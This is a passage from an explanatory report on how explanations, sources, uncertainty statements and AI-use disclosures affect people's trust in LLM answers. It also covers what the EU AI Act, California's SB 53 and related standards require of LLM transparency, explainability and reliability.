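Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the model is. In this experiment, adding one raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If those rates held for other models, the explanation would lead to more good decisions whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Today's best models are well above that on most everyday questions, which is a good argument for giving both sources and an explanation. The threshold is higher when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than doubting a right one. If accepting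 one wrong dose were as bad as ten needless checks, the model would have to be right more than about 93% of the time for the explanation to do more good than harm.

Sources helped most when people opened them. When the model's answer was wrong, participants reached the correct answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked at least one link and 24.2% of the time if they clicked none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect how careful they were. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. The links were also unusually good, since all led to real and relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages would presumably not help, and could make a wrong answer look better supported.

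Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. As models contradict themselves less, people will probably have fewer clues of this kind that an answer is wrong.

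Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many took the supporting details as a fairly faithful account of how ChatGPT reached its answer, especially when it worked in steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about LLMs firmly rejected that idea.

### Longer explanations and statements of uncertainty

A good explanation should at least help people judge how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested this with 301 participants and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each participant read the models' explanations for 40 answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities for those answers, which participants could not see.

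The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78% at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while people's estimates scored only 59% or 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that readers couldn't get from the explanations. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

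In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave long reasons, short reasons or none. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54% with the long explanations and 57% when they saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference small enough to be due to chance.

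The statements of certainty strongly affected people's confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if those statements were accurate. They kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as when "not sure" accompanied a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system that chose its wording this way throughout, but it suggests that accurate wording could help.

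On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and matched wording made their choices no more accurate, even though it improved their estimates. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources improved decisions, but the difference probably lies in the tasks. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one. Steyvers and colleagues used hard questions with four options, so a participant who rightly doubted the model still had three answers to choose from and no links to consult. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

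A warning needs to come with some way to act on it. A parent who reads that a chatbot is unsure about a dose can check the leaflet, but most people warned about an unfamiliar physics question can only guess. The type of warning also matters. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier experiments only some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on LLMs appropriately.

### Telling people that someone used AI

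Disclosure can also mean admitting to the use of AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied how this affects trust in the person or firm that admits it, rather than in the model. The University of Arizona's account of the research, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosure lowered trust every time. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

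Trust in people who disclosed using AI dropped even when they said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It dropped further when someone else exposed their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that trust still dropped, but by less, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann propose that disclosing AI use lowers trust because using AI violates an expectation that people do their own work. In their experiment, participants who read that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less typical, and the person as less committed and less authentic. These judgements lowered trust.

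In Mayer's terms, effort and sincerity are closer to benevolence and integrity than to ability. A student may feel let down by a professor who leaves the grading to software, even if the grades are accurate. Although these experiments are strong evidence of how people judge each other, they only weakly indicate whether people would rely on the AI's output.

### One line or a paragraph?

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with news readers. The 34 participants read short articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. In the first session, the articles carried no notice about AI. In the next two, 16 participants saw a one-line notice on each article. The other 18 saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

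| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |
| Chose to see an article's source | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |

The one-line notice didn't lower trust scores, whereas every form of disclosure lowered trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. This may be because the two teams measured different things. Prajod and colleagues asked whether an article was fair, unbiased and accurate, and a reader can say yes while thinking less of the journalist. Their sample of sixteen people was also too small to rule out a modest fall in trust. A less likely explanation is that the notice told readers little because nearly all of them already believed journalists used AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people knew about the AI use beforehand.

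Another weakness is that the session without notices always came first, so people may have changed their behaviour through practice or fatigue. Some said they had asked to see a source just to find out how the feature worked. The comparison between one-line and detailed notices avoids the ordering problem because both came in the later sessions, but it included very few people.

It is also unclear whether readers who check sources more often trust an article less, which the researchers assumed when they designed the study. In interviews, 22 participants gave interest in the topic as a reason for looking at a source, and 19 mentioned trust. Whatever their motive, readers who check sources are better placed to rely on an article appropriately.

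Prajod and colleagues excluded from the analysis six further participants who had failed to notice or read the notice in at least one session, despite being told to read it. The proportion who miss a notice is probably higher than six in 40 outside a laboratory, where nobody tells people to read it.

### Measuring perceived trustworthiness by questionnaire

Behavioural experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask users for their opinions instead. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues turned the eight principles of TrustLLM into eight statements, known as the PT-LLM-8. Each begins "I trust my primary LLM will", meaning the LLM the person uses most. People rate each statement from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

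| Dimension | What people trust the LLM to do | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Perform well across topics and situations | 7.95 |
| Laws and regulations | Comply with them in its responses | 7.65 |
| Safety | Avoid harmful or dangerous content | 7.50 |
| Transparency | Explain clearly how it generates responses | 7.30 |
| Accountability | Use feedback to address errors and biases | 7.22 |
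| Truthfulness | Provide accurate and reliable information | 7.07 |
| Fairness | Give unbiased and fair responses | 6.78 |
| Privacy | Handle personal data securely | 5.93 |

The researchers thought TrustLLM's "machine ethics" was too vague for users to judge, so they replaced it with compliance with laws. Experts reviewed the draft statements, and a pilot study checked that people understood the questionnaire. The researchers then recruited 966 people in the United Kingdom and kept 752, with an average age of 29. They removed incomplete responses, people who failed attention checks, and people who neither used an LLM often nor relied on one significantly. The averages therefore reflect committed users and exclude people who avoid LLMs because they distrust them.

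To find out whether the statements measure one attitude or several, the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for underlying factors that would explain why people's ratings rise and fall together. In one half of the sample, a single factor stood out and accounted for about 64% of the variation. They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of statements gives the same picture of a person. For standardised ratings it is

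α = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between them. With eight statements and an average correlation of 0.55, alpha is 4.4 ÷ 4.85, or about 0.91. Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 or 0.8 as good.

A test on the other half of the sample gave less clear support for a single factor. The RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.09, and values above 0.08 usually cause concern. Yankouskaya and colleagues attribute the high value to the measure's known upward bias in small models. Their simulation only partly supports this explanation, because 95% of the values it produced for a correct model lay between about 0.05 and 0.08. The researchers also had to allow some pairs of statements to be related for reasons other than the shared factor. Adding up the ratings still makes sense, because one overall attitude explains them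 reasonably well, though not completely.

The researchers asked for people's opinions and did not compare them with any model's performance, so a high score is not evidence about the model itself. Users can't see how a company stores their data, so their privacy ratings must come from reputation or guesswork. The single factor also suggests that people form a general impression and apply it to every statement, whereas in tests a model can be robust and still produce toxic text. Users can judge whether an explanation is clear but not whether it is faithful, so the rating of 7.30 for clear explanations is not evidence of faithfulness.

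Yankouskaya and colleagues say they want their scale to measure how people judge an LLM's qualities, which they distinguish from willingness to rely on it. But every statement begins with "I trust", which invites people to report their willingness. The scale would be most useful alongside test results for the same models. If users' ratings for truthfulness rose after an update while the error rate stayed the same, the developer would have evidence that trust and performance were diverging.

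### What users ask for

Users who discuss LLMs with researchers mostly ask for more information and more control. In *From keywords to semantics*, Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 27 doctoral students, academics, data service staff and analysts about using LLMs to find research data. Participants wanted a page of results so that they, not the LLM, could choose a dataset. They wanted to know each dataset's variables, completeness, advantages and drawbacks. They also asked for guidance on judging what the LLM had found.

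Halstead and colleagues conclude that transparency could overcome barriers such as bias, unreliable results and lack of trust. However, their participants responded to an imagined scenario, so the study shows what people expect would persuade them to use an LLM, not whether they would then use it well.

People's wishes don't always match their behaviour. Of the 34 news readers, 22 preferred the detailed notice, even though people who saw it were less willing to subscribe. Fifteen suggested a short notice that opens to show more, which would suit both hurried and curious readers. But few people might open it, since most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a link.

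In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied 63 people, mostly students and researchers, who tried CoSLR, a system that uses LLMs to draft each stage of a literature review. Users must approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes of use, 35% of participants rated their trust in AI-generated summaries without additional human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. But in their comments, participants asked for clearer links between statements and evidence, and for stronger checkpoints.

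Participants who trusted unchecked summaries more also tended to expect greater time savings. The correlation was weak (0.30) but plausible, because checking uses up the time that the system is supposed to save. The study did not record whether anyone checked the output or how accurate the summaries were, so it can't show that the 35% trusted too much. It does show that requiring approval doesn't guarantee a careful check. Islam and colleagues also cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which features that forced people to think reduced overreliance but were less popular than effortless ones. A company that designs only for user satisfaction could therefore remove the features that reduce overreliance.

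### When lower trust is an improvement

To judge whether a fall in trust is good or bad, we need to know where trust started and how well the system performs. Suppose parents believe that a pharmacy's chatbot gets 95% of doses right, when the true figure is 80%. A notice that includes its test results might lower their estimate to 82%, which is much closer to the truth. A bare label reading "AI-generated" might instead lower their estimate to 50%, which would double their error from 15 points to 30.

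There is some evidence that people often trust LLMs too much from the start. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and those in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted over three quarters of the wrong answers even when no explanation was given. The experiments on disclosing AI use are harder to interpret, because they measured how far trust fell but not how much trust the work deserved. For example, a 16% fall in students' trust would be sensible if AI made the professor's grading less accurate, but not if it made the grading fairer.

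A well-judged notice that is the same on every answer can correct people's overall level of trust, but it can't help them pick out the wrong answers. Parents would still need a source to check, or a statement of uncertainty that appears when the chatbot is likely to be wrong.

Disclosure may also be right for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In a study by Prajod and colleagues, participants spent their first session reading news that AI had edited or written, without being told so. Some later cited heavy use of AI as a reason not to subscribe, and readers who object to it can act on that objection only if the outlet discloses how it uses AI.

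The strongest practical objection is that the trust penalty falls on honest people. Schilke and Reimann warn that this can encourage others to hide their use of AI. Exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, but a firm may still keep more trust on average by staying silent if exposure is unlikely enough. For example, if disclosure lowered trust by 18% and exposure by 30%, silence would preserve more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below 60%. Voluntary disclosure will therefore tend to come from people who value honesty for its own sake or expect to be found out.

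## What do laws and standards require?

As of December 2026, the AI laws that apply to LLMs mostly require companies to disclose information. Few require them to explain individual decisions, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 states how often an LLM must be right. The EU has also postponed its accuracy and robustness rules until at least December 2027.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. In the Act's terms, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it for professional purposes. General-purpose models, which include LLMs, have separate rules.

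### Screening job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain in the EU buys software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The vendor built it on another company's LLM. The vendor is the provider of the screening system, the supermarket is the deployer, and the LLM's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model.

Software that screens job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, explains that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so they can't easily tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement alone doesn't change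 the classification, so having a manager approve each rejection would not be enough to avoid the rules.

| Dimension | Who must act | What they must do | For whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | LLM developer | Document the model's capabilities and limits (Article 53) | Vendor | Applies |
| Transparency | LLM developer | Summarise the training content (Article 53) | Everyone | Applies |
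| Transparency | Vendor | Ensure that any interview chatbot tells people it is AI (Article 50) | Applicants | Applies |
| Transparency | Vendor | Supply instructions that state accuracy and known limits (Article 13) | Supermarket | December 2027 |
| Transparency | Supermarket | Say that it uses the system (Article 26) | Applicants | December 2027 |
| Explainability | Supermarket | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Rejected applicants who ask | Applies on paper |
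| Reliability | Vendor | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Supermarket and applicants | December 2027 |

### What the EU postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. According to the Omnibus, the delay was needed mainly because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

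Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt from most of the Act unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that sold the first copy of a screening tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the accuracy rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged. It may benefit vendors of LLM products less, because they often replace the underlying model, but the Omnibus doesn't settle whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

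### Duties to disclose

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a chatbot must tell people it is AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The duty covers a chatbot that interviews applicants, but not software that ranks their applications in the background. The supermarket's own duty under the AI Act to tell applicants that it ranks them with an LLM doesn't start until December 2027.

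Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it. They are exempt only if someone has reviewed its substance or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation is also legally responsible for publishing it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission expects notices about chatbots to help people calibrate their trust.

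Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also keep more detailed records of training, testing and evaluation for regulators to request, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The public is entitled only to the summary. Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The exemption is generous, because a vendor who downloads a model's weights still can't tell from them how often the model misjudges an application.

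Article 13 will require the screening vendor to give the supermarket instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, circumstances that could make it perform worse and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. This information is close to what the hospital pharmacist in the earlier example wanted, but the applicants have no right to see it.

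California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. With each new model, they must publish a report that describes its intended uses and summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

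SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives readers more reason to believe a report required by the law than a voluntary one. But the law wouldn't help a rejected job applicant, because it doesn't require error rates for ordinary uses or explanations of decisions.

### Duties to explain

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system, affects the person significantly, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the right probably has little practical effect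 before December 2027.

The duty to explain falls on the supermarket, which knows the least about the LLM. The supermarket could reply that the software ranked the applicant 212th of 300, that a manager interviewed the top 20, and that the advertised job required a forklift licence. This would arguably satisfy Article 86, but it doesn't explain why the LLM produced that rank. If the supermarket asked the LLM for a reason and passed it on, the reason might be plausible but unfaithful, and Article 86 includes no test for faithfulness. Article 13 is no stricter, since it requires vendors to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

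The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, may already give some applicants more. People subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a mathematical formula would not be enough. This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation that an ordinary person can follow, which nobody can yet reliably produce for an LLM's output. The supermarket could avoid this duty by having a manager make a genuine decision on each application.

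South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" systems to plan how they will explain results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible. That qualification could exempt operators of LLMs from much of the requirement.

### Duties to be reliable

Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a reliability requirement. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article gives no figure for this level, but it requires providers to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

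How accurate software appears depends on the metric. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and the software recommends 40 of them along with 20 unsuitable ones. It classified 920 people correctly, so the vendor could declare 92% accuracy, even though the software rejected 60% of the suitable applicants. Software that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate. The software could also stay 92% accurate every month while giving the same application a different rank each time, and it's unclear whether Article 15 would count that as inconsistent.

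The EU AI Act's robustness rules are vague. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules for both high-risk systems and the most advanced general-purpose models. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15*, turns that article of the Act into yes-or-no checks, such as whether a provider has documented error rates and completed robustness tests. These checks are practical, but a provider could pass them with a poor system because they test record-keeping rather than reliability.

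The vendor of a hiring tool would also assess its own product and keep the evidence for regulators, because among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

### Standards, and who follows them

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirement it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

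The unfinished standards include the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, which matters most for transparency, explainability and reliability. One part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another covers accuracy and robustness. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but it doesn't give them the same legal presumption as a standard would.

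Organisations can adopt other standards voluntarily. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing results. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI, not the error rate of any model, so a certified vendor could still sell a poor screening tool. NIST's risk framework has no certificate. It groups the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

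A survey in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index asked organisations which rules influence how they practise responsible AI:

| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 65% | 60% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | – | 36% |
| NIST's framework | – | 33% |
| No regulatory influence | 17% | 12% |

About a third of the organisations surveyed named the ISO standard as an influence, and a similar share named NIST's framework. These are large shares for voluntary documents, but they don't show whether organisations act on them. Stanford HAI sees a shift towards AI-specific frameworks and technical standards, though the evidence is thin because the survey added both documents only in 2025 and has no earlier figures for comparison. In addition, 41% of organisations called regulatory uncertainty an obstacle to responsible AI.

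### Are duties to disclose really easier to check?

Five of the seven duties in the screening example concern transparency, though the exact count depends on how one divides the articles. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also emphasise transparency. The postponement was based on the level of risk, and the duties outside the high-risk chapter happen to be mostly about disclosure. It did not deliberately favour disclosure, since it also delayed the transparency duties in Article 13.

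Anyone can see whether a disclosure has been made, but checking whether it is complete can be harder. An inspector can open the interview chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as AI. The inspector can also find out in a few minutes whether a developer has published a training summary, but would need access to the training data to find out whether the summary is complete. Company transparency scores have the same weakness, because companies earn points for statements that the scorers don't test.

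Checking reliability requires test cases with known answers. Getting these is feasible for a dosing app but much harder for hiring, because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done in the job. An inspector checking an explanation could confirm that it was provided and was clear, but usually couldn't tell whether it was faithful.

Regulators can get information that the public can't. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to inspect premises, demand access to systems and fine companies for misleading answers. These powers mainly cover products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The supermarket's vendor used another company's LLM, so a national authority would supervise it. Delays in setting up those authorities were one reason for the postponement.

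### Binding rules and ageing definitions

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues called for binding law because companies can drop voluntary principles when they like. Common rules also spare a vendor from meeting different requirements in each of the EU's 27 countries. The AI Act makes the rules only partly uniform. A clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers, so the supermarket may face stricter rules in one country than in another.

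Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus mostly made cosmetic changes and delayed the requirements. The main high-risk requirements do remain largely intact, so anyone who thought them excessive in 2024 has little reason to change their mind.

Another worry, supported by the Act's history, is that legal definitions will outlast the technology they describe. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and member states had to add one. By 2026, before the main high-risk rules had started, the EU was rewriting the definition of a "safety component" and adding a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could become outdated just as quickly if developers learn to train equally capable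 models with less computing.

Both laws provide for updates. The Commission can update the documentation that Article 53 requires without a new act of Parliament, and a Californian agency must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year. Broad words such as "appropriate" also remain usable as technology changes, but they don't tell companies exactly what to do. It makes sense to put the duty in law and the test method in a standard, because experts can revise a standard more easily. But if the standard on accuracy is still unfinished in December 2027, the screening vendor will have to decide for itself whether 92% is appropriate.
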